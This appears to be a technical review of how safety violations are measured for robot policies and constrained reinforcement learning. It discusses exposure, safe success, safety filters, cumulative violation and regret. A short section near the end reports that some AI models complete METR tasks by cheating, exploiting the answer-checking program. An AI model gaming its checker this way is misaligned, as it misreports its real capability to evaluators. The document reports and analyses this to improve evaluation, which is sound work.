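Weighting violations by harm is defensible under fairly narrow conditions. The harms need a common unit that means something outside the simulator, such as repair cost or lost component life. They also need to add up, so that two violations of equal weight are as bad as one of twice that weight. Finally, shifting harm from one constraint to another has to be acceptable to whoever bears it. The two temperatures of the heat exchanger might qualify if an engineer can convert each excess into wear on the same component, although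 wear rarely grows in proportion to temperature. Damage to boxes and injuries to people do not qualify, because damaging fewer boxes does not make up for injuring someone.

Where the weights are uncertain, the designer can check whether plausible changes to them alter the ranking of policies. If one policy touches 20 boxes per shift and no people, and another touches 10 boxes and one person, then with a box weighted at 1 the second policy is worse whenever a person weighs more than 10. Someone who sets that weight at 50 and someone who sets it at 5,000 will rank the policies the same way. If the ranking flips within the range of reasonable weights, the total reflects the choice of weights more than the behaviour of the policies. In either case, the designer should fix the weights before seeing results and publish the rate and magnitude for each constraint beside the total, so that readers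 can recalculate it with their own weights.

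## Whether a low violation rate reflects safe behaviour

If one policy breaks its constraints in 17% of episodes and another in 24%, we can conclude that the first is safer only if three assumptions hold. The policies must have met the same hazards equally often, because a policy can get a low rate by avoiding them. The test must be one in which a careless policy would have broken the constraints. The safe behaviour must also have come from the policy, not from another component that corrected its actions. Each assumption can fail in practice, and unequal exposure to hazards can move a policy from near the top of a ranking to near the bottom.

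### Policies that rarely touch anything

Exposure is how often a policy encounters situations in which it could break a constraint. *MANIGUARD* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured exposure for a simulated robot arm doing 200 household tasks, grouped into six families. In Clutter, the arm must retrieve an object from crowded tableware without toppling or dropping anything. Cabinet and Stack have similar rules for putting things into a drawer and handling piles of dishes, respectively. In Lid and Jar, the arm must close a container before moving it, and in Dusty it must never touch or drop the food.

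The safety rules are formulas in temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "until" to ordinary logic. The rule for Jar, for example, is that the arm must not lift the jar until the jar is closed. Software turns each formula into an automaton, a machine with a few states that reads physical facts from the simulator at every step. When the arm breaks the rule, the automaton enters a state it can never leave. The automaton does not interfere with the arm, and the episode continues after a violation, so each episode can be a safe success, an unsafe success, a safe failure or an unsafe failure.

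The rule for Jar does not require the arm ever to close the jar, so an arm that never moves satisfies it. Peng and colleagues chose this form of "until" deliberately, since the stricter form would count an idle arm as unsafe. To keep idleness visible, they call an episode engaged once any part of the arm touches an object that matters to the task. They do not charge the policy with violations that precede this contact. Only engaged episodes can then count as unsafe, which gives an exact identity:

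$$\Pr(\text{violation}) = \Pr(\text{engaged}) \times \Pr(\text{violation} \mid \text{engaged}).$$

The policies are vision-language-action models, neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output arm movements. Peng and colleagues tested three of them both as released and after fine-tuning on 40 demonstrations per task. Every demonstration completed the task without a violation. A fourth model, GR00T N1.6, has only a fine-tuned version. The figures below cover 600 episodes per policy, three for each task.

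| Policy | Engaged | Violation rate once engaged | Overall violation rate | Safe success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$, as released | 41.3% | 54.0% | 22.3% | 0.3% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, fine-tuned | 83.7% | 20.9% | 17.5% | 29.8% |
| $\pi_0$, as released | 56.3% | 29.6% | 16.7% | 0.2% |
| $\pi_0$, fine-tuned | 95.8% | 24.8% | 23.8% | 27.0% |
| SmolVLA, as released | 33.0% | 51.2% | 16.8% | 0% |
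| SmolVLA, fine-tuned | 88.7% | 42.1% | 37.3% | 7.5% |
| GR00T N1.6, fine-tuned | 87.0% | 32.2% | 28.0% | 15.5% |

The released versions have respectable overall violation rates, with no violations in 78% to 83% of episodes, but they complete almost no tasks. In half to four-fifths of the violation-free episodes, the arm never touched a relevant object. SmolVLA as released has the second-lowest overall violation rate of the seven policies, but the second-highest once the arm engages with a relevant object.

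Fine-tuning $\pi_{0.5}$ cut its violation rate once engaged by more than half, but engagement doubled, so the overall violation rate fell only from 22.3% to 17.5%. If engagement had not changed, the overall rate would have fallen to about 8.7%. Fine-tuning $\pi_0$ raised the overall rate, because engagement grew by a factor of 1.7 while the violation rate once engaged fell only by a factor of 1.2.

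The effect is larger in single task families. On Cabinet, eight demonstrations per task were enough to raise the engagement of $\pi_{0.5}$ from 18% to 98%. Its overall violation rate rose from 13% to 34%, even though the rate among engaged episodes fell from 73% to 35%. The overall rate can also fall while the rate among engaged episodes rises. When Peng and colleagues moved the objects in the Jar tasks to new positions, the overall violation rate of the fine-tuned $\pi_{0.5}$ dropped from 38% to 35%. But the arm reached a relevant object in only 40 of 78 episodes, down from 77, and broke the rule in 67% of those, up from 39%.

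Conditioning on engagement does not make exposure fully equal, because touching an object is only the start of most tasks. An arm that touches a jar but cannot lift it has no chance of lifting it while it is open. The timing of violations suggests that this matters. The released models and the fine-tuned SmolVLA typically break a rule within the first 5% of the time remaining after contact. In Stack, the fine-tuned $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$ typically break one about a quarter of the way through that time, so they have had time to reach hazards that the weaker policies never met. The pooled rate can also hide a deterioration. On Dusty, fine-tuning raised the engaged violation rate of $\pi_0$ from 27% to 41%, although its rate over all families fell.

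### When exposure changes the ranking

Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEMANIP*, also used temporal-logic monitors on simulated arms, and found that correcting for exposure did not change the ranking of policies. They used two existing suites, testing all seven policies on 40 tabletop tasks from LIBERO and five of the seven on 50 kitchen tasks from RoboCasa365, with 50 episodes per task. They measured exposure by counting triggered events, the moments when a rule starts to apply. Grasping an object, for example, triggers the rule that the grasp must stay stable until release. If rule $\varphi$ has $N_\varphi$ triggered events and $V_\varphi$ violations, the corrected rate is $V_\varphi / N_\varphi$. A monitor normally stops being useful after the first violation, so each one has a recovery condition that resets it and lets it count repeated violations in one episode.

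The two results are compatible. Suppose policy A has exposure $E_A$ and a violation rate per exposure of $q_A$, and B has $E_B$ and $q_B$. If A is the safer policy per exposure, it still has the higher overall rate whenever

$$\frac{E_A}{E_B} > \frac{q_B}{q_A}.$$

Correcting for exposure reverses the order of two policies only if their exposure differs by more than their risk does, and in the opposite direction. In the experiments by Peng and colleagues, this happens when a policy that mostly stands still is compared with one that acts. The correction does not change the order of the four fine-tuned policies, which all engage in 84% to 96% of episodes. Huang and colleagues tested only policies that had already been adapted to the test suite by their developers, so their comparison resembles the one among the fine-tuned policies.

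The two measures of exposure also move in opposite directions as policies improve. Engagement rises, while triggered events per episode fall, because a struggling policy drops things, grasps them again and bumps into the furniture. Across both suites, the correlation between triggered events and success is −0.97. On LIBERO, better policies also break fewer rules per event, so exposure and risk fall together and dividing by exposure is unlikely to change the ranking. On RoboCasa365, the more successful policies are if anything slightly worse per event (a correlation of 0.66, but with only five policies), and the differences in exposure were evidently too small to change the ranking.

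Correcting violation counts for exposure mattered where some rules triggered much more often than others. On RoboCasa365, collision rules trigger 8 to 19 times per episode, while the rule that a released object must settle triggers only about twice. Collisions therefore dominate a raw count of violations, but the risk per event is comparable for the two. The corrected rate can exceed 1, so it is not always a probability. The rule against touching clean items after raw food has 1.15 to 1.96 violations per event because one contamination can lead to several forbidden contacts.

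A good objection to correcting for exposure is that a policy partly controls its own exposure. A careful driver avoids icy roads, and a rate per icy kilometre does not reflect that. Huang and colleagues compared three ways of training the same model, GR00T N1.5. Success tripled from the worst method to the best, while violations and triggered events each fell by 26%, so the rate of violations per event stayed at about 0.05. They attribute the reduction in violations to lower exposure, with no improvement in reliability per event. That is right but incomplete, because the kitchen's owner still has 26% fewer violations, and fumbling fewer grasps is a good way to achieve that. The overall rate is the better guide to expected harm when the policy will work in the test conditions, while the corrected rate is better for predicting what happens when something outside the policy's control, such as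 a busier kitchen, changes its exposure.

Both research groups therefore report more than one figure. Huang and colleagues also report coverage, the share of a task's rules that an episode triggers, measured against the rules that human demonstrations trigger. Coverage rises with success (a correlation of 0.98), so a policy with a low violation rate and low coverage probably stalled early.

### Successes that break the rules

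The safe success rate avoids rewarding idleness because it counts only episodes in which the policy completes the task and breaks no constraint. With $S_i = 1$ for a completed task and $V_i = 1$ for a violation in episode $i$,

$$\text{success rate} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i S_i(1 - V_i)}_{\text{safe success}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i S_i V_i}_{\text{unsafe success}}.$$

In *SAFESTAGE*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 97 simulated tasks, each designed to have a direct, unsafe solution and at least one safe one. In one task, the instruction is to move a coffee can onto a plate, but a bottle is resting on the can. Moving the can straight away completes the task but knocks the bottle down. The hazard in this task is present in the initial scene. In others, it lies in the movement itself or in what the arm leaves behind, such as a bottle too close to the edge of a shelf.

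Four policies that had not been trained on these tasks completed 33.7% of episodes on average, 9.8% safely and 23.9% unsafely, so about 71% of the completed tasks involved a violation. For Peng and colleagues' fine-tuned policies, that share is 6% to 21%. The gap is weak evidence about which policies are safer, because the obvious solution is always unsafe in one suite but often safe in the other.

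Luo and colleagues also warn that a policy can have a low violation rate because it fails before reaching the dangerous part of a task. Of the four policies, GR00T N1.7 has the lowest violation rate on hazards in the final state (39%) and the lowest overall success rate (11%). Luo and colleagues suspect that the two are connected, and the averages over all four policies support this. On the final-state tasks, 35.2% of episodes succeed, 52.1% contain a violation, and 29.7% do both. The violation rate is therefore about 84% among successes but only 35% among failures, so a policy that rarely succeeds will look safer on these tasks for that reason alone.

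A violation rate can fall because an agent completes fewer tasks. When the instruction described the specific hazard, the violation rate on final-state tasks fell from 52.1% to 45.7%, but success also fell, from 35.2% to 25.8%. The violation rates within successes and within failures barely changed (to 83% and 33%). Had they stayed constant, the drop in success alone would have lowered the overall rate to about 47.4%, so roughly three-quarters of the improvement came from completing fewer tasks. Similarly, when Huang and colleagues gave a policy a long list of safety instructions, the share of episodes with a violation fell from 71.8% to 65.1%, while success fell from 43.9% to 6.9%.

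Safe success seems to transfer from simulation to physical robots better than the violation rate does. Peng and colleagues ran three policies on a real arm in scenes that approximately matched the simulated ones, with 30 episodes in each of twelve combinations of policy, task and condition. The simulated and physical figures had a correlation of 0.88 for safe success and only 0.09 for the violation rate. The comparison is small, and a human operator scored the physical episodes while the automata scored the simulated ones, so the difference in scoring may explain part of the disagreement.

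The safe success rate does not distinguish between the episodes that fall outside it. A policy that succeeds safely 30% of the time and otherwise stands still scores the same as one that otherwise breaks plates. The fine-tuned $\pi_{0.5}$ and $\pi_0$ are a mild example. Their success rates are nearly identical (31.8% and 32.0%) and their safe success rates differ by under three points, but $\pi_{0.5}$ has a violation in 17.5% of episodes and $\pi_0$ in 23.8%. Reporting all four outcomes, plus engagement, makes such differences visible.

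### Constraints that the test never puts under pressure

A constraint is binding if the best policy for the task alone would break it. If that policy stays within the constraint anyway, a test cannot distinguish a method that handles constraints well from one that ignores them. The Lagrangian methods show why. At the optimum of a constrained Markov decision process, the multiplier $\lambda^*$ and the expected cost normally satisfy

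$$\lambda^*\,(J_C^{\pi^*} - d) = 0,$$

so $\lambda^*$ is zero whenever the expected cost is below the budget $d$. The price on cost then disappears and PPO-Lagrangian is optimising the same thing as plain PPO.

CRAX, the suite by Tomilin and colleagues, has tasks on which even plain PPO stays within the budget of 25. If a constrained method is rated "safe" on such a task, that is no evidence that its safety mechanism works. But plain PPO staying within the budget does not prove that the constraint is non-binding, because PPO may not have found the best policy. For example, a humanoid that never learned to run will stay under any speed limit. The unconstrained baseline is informative only if its reward shows that it learned the task.

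Lack of skill does not explain the absence of violations on Clutter. The seven policies ran 5,775 episodes in this family, including episodes with changed colours, wording, positions and backgrounds, and the monitor recorded no violations. The fine-tuned $\pi_0$ completed 81% of the standard episodes and touched a relevant object in all of them. The fine-tuned SmolVLA breaks a rule in 78% of its engaged episodes on Stack, yet the monitor never recorded it toppling or dropping anything on Clutter. Perhaps violations are hard to commit in these scenes, or perhaps the monitor misses them. The violation rate alone cannot distinguish these explanations, but a test with a scripted arm that sweeps through the tableware could.

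Because Clutter supplies more than a quarter of the episodes, it makes every pooled figure look better. Among engaged episodes, $\pi_0$ as released has a violation rate of 29.6%, against 54.0% for $\pi_{0.5}$, but much of the gap comes from Clutter, which accounts for 143 of the 338 engaged episodes for $\pi_0$ and only 30 of the 248 for $\pi_{0.5}$. Without Clutter, the rates are 51% and 61%. Recalculating from the published counts shows that excluding Clutter changes the share of successes that are unsafe even more.

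| Fine-tuned policy | Unsafe share of successes, all tasks | Without Clutter |
|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 6% (12 of 191) | 20% (12 of 59) |
| $\pi_0$ | 16% (30 of 192) | 52% (30 of 58) |
| GR00T N1.6 | 21% (25 of 118) | 76% (25 of 33) |
| SmolVLA | 21% (12 of 57) | 92% (12 of 13) |

The last two rows are based on few successes, but the direction is the same for all four policies. Overall, 6% to 21% of successes are unsafe, but this averages over one family where violations never happen and others where, for most of these policies, more than half of successes involve a violation.

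A test suite can guard against this before anyone runs a policy. For each task, Luo and colleagues checked that a direct unsafe solution triggers the evaluator and that at least one safe solution does not. The monitor also needs to be checked for both false alarms and missed violations. Huang and colleagues ran theirs on human demonstrations and found violations in 0.73% of cases on RoboCasa365, compared with 6.6% for the policies. They find the small non-zero rate reassuring, since people sometimes knock into furniture and a rate of exactly zero would suggest that the monitor wasn't working. A human reviewer then confirmed all 81 violations and all 19 of the clean cases in a spot check. This is strong evidence against false alarms but much weaker evidence against missed violations, which would make a low rate misleading.

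### Safety that comes from a filter

If a policy running behind a safety filter has no violations, the credit may belong to the policy, to the filter, or to both. The intervention rate helps to separate them. It is the share of steps at which the filter changes the proposed action $u_k^{\text{nom}}$ by more than a small tolerance $\epsilon$:

$$\text{intervention rate} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k} \mathbf{1}\big[\,\|u_k^{\text{safe}} - u_k^{\text{nom}}\| > \epsilon\,\big].$$

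Sometimes no available action meets the filter's condition, for instance because the motors are too weak. Many filters then relax the condition by an amount $\xi_k \ge 0$, called slack, which they penalise. The slack rate is the share of steps with $\xi_k$ above a small tolerance. Suppose a drone's filter changes the action at 300 of 1,000 steps and needs slack at 50, and the drone never drops below its height limit. The violation rate is 0%, the intervention rate is 30% and the slack rate is 5%. The filter provided no assurance at those 50 steps, and the drone stayed above the limit for some other reason, possibly luck.

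Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, use both rates as diagnostics. Their filter learns its model from data. It maps the state to a longer list of features $z$ whose evolution is approximately linear, $z_{k+1} \approx A z_k + B u_k$, and describes the safe region by a function $h(z) \ge 0$. It then picks the action by solving

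$$\min_{u,\ \xi \ge 0}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|u - u_k^{\text{nom}}\|^2 + \lambda_\xi\, \xi^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(Az_k + Bu) \ge (1-\eta)\,h(z_k) + \rho - \xi.$$

The parameter $\eta$ limits how much of the remaining distance to the boundary the system may use in one step. With $\eta = 0.1$ and a drone 1 metre above its limit, the drone must still be at least 0.9 metres above it after the next step. The margin $\rho$ adds an allowance for errors in the learned model, based on the model's errors on held-out data. If $\rho$ is 0.05 metres, the requirement becomes 0.95 metres.

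Kushwaha and Biron combined the filter with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard learning algorithm. In two tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making the cart follow a path, the combination had no violations on any seed and earned at least as much reward as SAC alone. On two simulated running robots with speed limits, it reduced violations only in some settings. The model errors were large there, so $\rho$ was large and the filter often used slack. Kushwaha and Biron say that the slack variable is a sign of trouble and does not certify safety.

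The zero violation rate on the cart reflects the policy and the filter together. The training method tries to make the policy rely less on the filter by penalising proposed actions that break the filter's condition, and a falling intervention rate would be evidence that this works. Without such a penalty, training does little to teach a policy to propose safe actions, because the filter corrects unsafe ones before they do any damage.

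If the policy and its safety filter always operate together, their combined violation rate is the relevant one, and a high intervention rate is mainly a concern for performance. If someone may switch the filter off, or reuse the policy on a machine whose filter has a worse model, the policy's violation rate without the filter is needed. The intervention rate is an imperfect substitute, because a cautious filter also changes actions that would have been harmless. Running the policy in simulation with the filter off measures this rate directly.

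### Whether doing nothing is safe

A robot arm parked above a table is safe, so a policy that rarely moves it deserves its low violation rate. The arm's motors or brakes hold it in place, and nothing on the table changes unless the arm changes it. The released models looked untrained, and they did keep the crockery intact. However, their violation rates cannot be used to predict how safe a version that does the job would be. When fine-tuning made SmolVLA act, its overall violation rate rose from 16.8% to 37.3%, even though it had become somewhat safer per engaged episode.

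The reply is false for a drone in flight. If a drone hovers at 10 metres and its policy outputs zero thrust, it falls below the 2-metre minimum height in about 1.3 seconds. Repeating the last action is not safe either. With the extra 0.3 kg of payload from the earlier example, the thrust that used to keep the drone hovering lets it sink below the limit in about 2.7 seconds. Stopping a car in the fast lane of a motorway is similarly unsafe. Doing nothing is safe only if it keeps the system in its safe set, where violations are still avoidable, as it does for a drone on the ground.

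Even for a robot arm, whether inaction counts as a violation depends on the rule and on when the arm stops. Huang and colleagues include rules with deadlines. One requires an object to come to rest within 5 seconds of release. Another requires an arm that hits an obstacle while closing a door to pull back and reopen the door, so an arm that freezes with the door jammed against a bowl breaks this rule. Such rules penalise some kinds of inaction, but only after the policy has done something to trigger them, so an arm that never moves still passes.

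### The same problem in scoring AI models

The question of how to score an unsafe success also arises outside robotics. METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. Some models complete tasks by cheating, for example by exploiting the program that checks the answer. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and over 270 hours if it counts as success. METR does not consider these figures robust, but the scoring rule alone changes the result by a factor of more than twenty. On the tasks by Luo and colleagues, counting unsafe successes as failures lowers the success rate from 33.7% to 9.8%.

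## Violations during training, in use and after conditions change

A drone may stay above its minimum height on every flight after training that crashed a thousand drones. Whether those crashes count against the learning method depends on where the training took place.

A crash in a simulator harms nobody, so only the finished policy matters. Some training schemes exploit this. In one CRAX experiment, Tomilin and colleagues trained a policy with plain PPO, which ignores costs, for half of the training steps and with constrained algorithms for the rest. On the hardest level of Pathway, where a two-legged walker has to avoid hazard zones, this worked better than constrained training from the start, which produced policies too cautious to use their cost budget. On Reach, the robot-arm task, all but one of the methods still exceeded the budget after the second half.

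When a robot trains on hardware, every violation physically happens. A CRAX run lasts 500 million steps, and each step of the simulated humanoid represents 0.015 seconds, so a run corresponds to 87 days of continuous movement. A physical robot that spent half that time learning without regard to violations would need many repairs.

A policy that keeps learning in use never finishes training, so there is no final version to test. For a delivery drone that adapts to each new payload, the relevant measure is the number of violations per adaptation.

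How the cost changes during training matters in simulation too. If it keeps rising above and falling below the budget, whether the final policy is safe depends on when training stops.

### Adding up the cost of learning

When Ray and colleagues released Safety Gym in 2019, they proposed the cost rate as a measure of safety during training. It is the total cost of all training steps divided by their number $T$:

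$$\rho_c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t.$$

The cost rate is useful when each unit of cost is a separate harm, such as a broken propeller. But it falls when training continues after the policy has become safe. A method that incurs 100,000 units of cost in its first million steps and none later has a cost rate of 0.01 after 10 million steps and 0.005 after 20 million, although the damage is the same. Comparing runs of different lengths therefore requires the total cost as well.

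The cost rate also does not depend on the budget. Suppose the budget is 25 per episode and four successive episodes have costs of 45, 5, 45 and 5. Two of them exceed the budget by 20 each, but if all episodes have the same length, the cost rate is the same as for four episodes with a cost of 25 each.

Cumulative violation, as Tomilin and colleagues define it, counts only the excess. Let $\hat C(t)$ be the policy's average cost per episode, measured in evaluation episodes after $t$ steps of training. Then

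$$\text{CumViol} = \frac{1}{d\,(T_1 - T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1} \max\big(\hat C(t) - d,\ 0\big)\,dt,$$

where $d$ is the budget and training runs from $T_0$ to $T_1$. A value of 0.5 means that the excess, averaged over all of training, was half the budget. The maximum in the formula is essential, as the four episodes show.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost per episode | (45 + 5 + 45 + 5) / 4 | 25 |
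| Signed excess | 20 − 20 + 20 − 20 | 0 |
| Positive excess | 20 + 0 + 20 + 0 | 40 |
| Average overshoot, as a share of the budget | 40 / (4 × 25) | 0.4 |

With signed excess, episodes under the budget offset those over it, so the sequence looks fully compliant. This is appropriate if the budget is a total for all of training, like a fixed stock of spare parts, but not if it limits what is tolerable at any one time, because staying well under the limit in one episode does not undo an overrun in another.

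Cancellation can return because $\hat C(t)$ is a mean over episodes, so low-cost episodes still offset high-cost ones within an evaluation. Policy B from the earlier example, which costs 1,000 in one episode out of 50 and nothing in the others, has a mean cost of 20. This is below the budget of 25, so the policy has no cumulative violation. If the excess is taken for each episode before averaging, the result is 975/50 = 19.5 per episode, or 0.78 of the budget. Neither order is wrong in itself. A constraint on expected cost applies to the mean, and random variation alone will push some episodes of a compliant policy over 25. But researchers have to report whether they averaged or took the maximum first.

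A learning agent deliberately varies its actions to explore, and separate evaluation episodes may not show the extra violations this causes. When the agent trains on hardware, violations should therefore be added up over the training episodes.

### Weak and strong regret

Learning theory draws the same distinction under the name of regret, the accumulated shortfall of a learning process compared with what it should have achieved. For a sequence of policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_K$, one per episode, the weak and strong forms of constraint regret are

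$$R_{\text{weak}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_C(\pi_k) - d\big), \qquad R_{\text{strong}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\big(J_C(\pi_k) - d,\ 0\big),$$

where $J_C(\pi_k)$ is the expected cost of the $k$-th policy. If the expected costs alternate between 45 and 5, weak regret never exceeds 20, however long training lasts. Strong regret grows by 20 every second episode, without limit.

Lagrangian methods lend themselves to guarantees of the weak form, and their update rule shows why. After each episode the multiplier changes by a step size $\eta$ times the excess, but never drops below zero:

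$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(\lambda_k + \eta\,(J_C(\pi_k) - d),\ 0\big) \ \ge\ \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_C(\pi_k) - d).$$

Adding up the inequality over $K$ episodes gives

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_C(\pi_k) - d\big) \ \le\ \frac{\lambda_{K+1} - \lambda_1}{\eta}.$$

Any proof that the multiplier stays bounded therefore also bounds the signed excess, but not the positive excess. In the alternating example, the multiplier rises by $20\eta$ after each over-budget episode and falls by $20\eta$ after each under-budget one, so it stays bounded even though half of the episodes exceed the budget.

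These swings occur in practice. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) attributes them to the multiplier's delay. When the policy first exceeds the budget, the multiplier is still small and does little to correct the policy. The multiplier has grown large by the time the policy is back within the budget, so it makes the policy overcautious until it shrinks again.

In *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) proved strong-form bounds for algorithms that replan in every episode by solving a linear program over an estimated model, but only weak-form bounds for Lagrangian algorithms. In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) then gave a strong-form guarantee for a Lagrangian algorithm stabilised with an additional regularisation term.

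Both results assume finitely many states and actions, episodes of fixed length, and an environment that never changes. The Lagrangian result also requires that some policy satisfies the constraint with a margin. Neither result covers a robot with continuous joint angles and a neural network policy. Even in the setting they do cover, "sublinear" strong regret only means that the average excess per episode shrinks towards zero as training continues. If total excess grows with $\sqrt{K}$, for example, four times as many episodes bring twice the total excess. The guarantee does not rule out large violations early in training, when the learner has the least data about the system.

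### Cumulative violation in CRAX

Tomilin and colleagues calculated cumulative violation for four constrained methods on the easiest level of all eight CRAX tasks, with ten seeds each. PPOLag and PPOPID are Lagrangian methods. P3O raises a penalty on cost while the policy is over budget, and FOCOPS limits how far each update can move the policy while bounding its expected cost.

On Velocity, where a humanoid runs under a speed limit, all four methods finished within the budget, but three exceeded it during training. P3O's average overshoot was larger than the budget itself. If episodes last 1,000 steps, a run has half a million episodes, and an average excess of 25 per episode adds up to 12.5 million units of cost that would not appear in a table of final results.

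FOCOPS was the exception, but it barely learned to do the task. Cumulative violation therefore needs to be reported with the reward, just as a violation rate does.

The two Lagrangian methods also differed in cumulative violation, which final results don't show. PPOPID, which is designed to damp the multiplier's swings, had less than PPOLag on every task where either violated the constraint. P3O had the most violations on every task that had any, except Circle, and it also learned fastest on average.

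Violations during training depended heavily on the task. No method ever exceeded the budget on Height or Pathway, where even plain PPO finishes within it. On Push and Circle, every method noticeably violated the constraint. Tomilin and colleagues attribute this to the need to discover which behaviour is unsafe before avoiding it. If that is right, some violations are unavoidable for a method that starts without a model, but a method that had one could avoid them.

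### When the violations happen

Two training runs can have the same total number of violations even if violations become rarer over time in only one of them. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani, 2026) reports what percentage of training had passed by the time 90% of all violations had occurred. Its algorithm learns a barrier function alongside the policy. The function is low at starting states and high at unsafe ones, and limiting how fast it can rise bounds the probability of reaching an unsafe state. When the algorithm detects a violation of the barrier's conditions, it replaces the policy's action with the nearest one that a simple local model predicts to be safe. Both the barrier and the local model come from data collected during training, so the protection should improve as training goes on.

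| Simulated system | Violations in training | 90% reached after | Violations after that point (approx.) | Mean cost per test episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 24 | 7% of training | 2 | 0 |
| Humanoid | 923 | 21% | 92 | 0 |
| Two-legged walker | 7,289 | 27% | 729 | 0 |
| Four-legged "ant" | 105,113 | 53% | 10,511 | 0 |
| Hopping robot | 5,250 | 69% | 525 | 0 |
| Swinging pendulum | 4,211 | 82% | 421 | 7.8 |
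| Car in a valley | 342 | 82% | 34 | 18.2 |

Majumdar and colleagues conclude that violations decrease significantly in the later stages of training. This is true of the first three systems, but their figures should be compared with 90% rather than 100%, because a process that never improves reaches 90% of its violations after 90% of training. If a system reaches 90% of its violations after 82% of training, its violation rate from then on is about half the earlier rate, which is a modest decline. The pendulum and the car are also the two systems whose finished policies still incur costs in testing.

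A finished policy can behave very differently from how it did during training. The ant's policy has no cost in testing, after more than 105,000 violations in training. About 10,500 of those came in the second half of training, more than any other system had in its entire training.

A percentage of this kind can improve when training gets worse. A training process with 1,000 violations spread evenly over training scores 90%. If it had 9,000 more violations in the first 1% of training, its score would improve to about 1%, despite ten times as many violations. The percentage is only useful when reported with the number of violations.

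Majumdar and colleagues give these figures only for their own algorithm, on the grounds that the four Lagrangian baselines are not formulated to allow a stated probability of violation. But visits to unsafe states can be counted for any algorithm, whatever problem it was designed to solve. Without the baselines' counts, the results do not show whether the barrier made training safer. They show only that training involved hundreds of violations or more for four of the five policies that had no cost in testing.

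### How long it takes to return to safety

Belouadah and colleagues define two measures for training that moves in and out of compliance with a cost limit. They divide training into 500 epochs of 20,000 steps and compare each epoch's average episode cost with the limit. Violation frequency is the share of epochs over the limit, excluding the first 30% of training. Time to safety is the average number of epochs from the start of a violation until the cost is back within the limit.

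Their algorithm, CSPO, aims to shorten the return. While the policy is over budget by an amount $g > 0$, it adds a correction to the ordinary multiplier, giving an effective multiplier of

$$\lambda_{\text{eff}} = \lambda + \alpha\,\frac{g}{\|\nabla g\|^2}.$$

The gradient $\nabla g$ measures how strongly the cost responds to changes in the policy's parameters, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the excess to remove at once. The correction acts immediately, before $\lambda$ has grown. It is smaller where the cost responds strongly and a large correction would overshoot.

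CSPO had the shortest time to safety on six of nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds per task. The table compares it with two other methods on two running tasks. CUP first improves the reward and then projects the policy back towards the constraint. Belouadah and colleagues list a "number of violations" per run. This must be the number of epochs over the limit, because otherwise some of the counts multiplied by the average duration would exceed the length of training. Dividing this number by the time to safety gives a rough count of separate violations.

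| Task and method | Epochs over the limit | Time to safety (epochs) | Separate violations (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, CSPO | 123 | 5.2 | 24 |
| Ant, PPO-Lagrangian | 122 | 14.0 | 9 |
| Humanoid, CSPO | 101 | 4.9 | 21 |
| Humanoid, CUP | 36 | 6.3 | 6 |

On the ant, CSPO returns to safety almost three times as fast as PPO-Lagrangian but spends the same number of epochs over the limit, because it exceeds the limit more often. On the humanoid, CUP takes longer to recover from each violation but spends only about a third as many epochs over the limit. A short time to safety can mean that a method recovers quickly, or that it exceeds the limit often but only slightly. For example, a single 20-epoch violation gives an average time to safety of 20 epochs. Adding twenty one-epoch violations lowers the average to 1.9 but doubles the total time over the limit.

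The ant results also show cancellation. Over the last 100 epochs, PPO-Lagrangian's cost averages 24.3 (an interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters), so it counts as safe under a limit of 25. Yet between a quarter and a third of its epochs were over the limit, depending on whether the count includes the early part of training. If violations continue to the end of training, a user who stops at an arbitrary epoch has a fair chance of getting an unsafe policy.

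Violation frequency leaves out the first 30% of training, which makes sense for judging whether a method settles down. But this makes it unsuitable for training on hardware, where early violations do as much damage as late ones. In the experiments by Majumdar and colleagues, three of the seven systems had more than 90% of their violations in that period. Time to safety can't be fully measured for a violation that lasts until training stops, because it has no return time. Dropping that violation would remove the worst case from the average, so its duration up to that point should be included as a lower bound.

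Belouadah and colleagues also report reward preservation, the reward after a recovery divided by the reward before the violation. A value near 1 normally means that the policy did not become safer by giving up on the task. But the ratio misleads when rewards are negative. On the task where a car presses buttons, the PID-Lagrangian method has a final reward of −1.36 and a reward preservation of 0.83. A rise in reward from −1.2 to −1.0 during a recovery would also give 0.83, so a gain would look like a loss. Subtracting the reward before the violation from the reward after the recovery avoids this problem.

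### Measures aligned to a change

For a policy that adapts in use, violations should cluster after each change in conditions. An average over months of operation dilutes the cluster. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, uses three measures intended to expose it. With $v_t = 1$ at an unsafe step and 0 otherwise, the peak rolling violation rate is the highest rate in any window of $W$ consecutive steps:

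$$\text{peak} = \max_t\ \frac{1}{W}\sum_{k=t-W+1}^{t} v_k, \qquad W = 1000.$$

The peak rate of unsafe steps depends on the window length $W$. A burst of 50 unsafe steps in a row gives a peak of at least 5% with $W = 1000$ and at least 50% with $W = 100$. Longer tests contain more windows and tend to have higher peaks, so only tests of equal length are comparable.

The other two measures are averaged over all changes. The early violation rate covers the first 1,000 steps after a change, and the late rate covers steps 3,000 to 5,000. A high early rate with a low late rate indicates that the policy adapted after initial violations. If both rates are high, the policy has not adapted, and if both are low, the change had little effect on violations.

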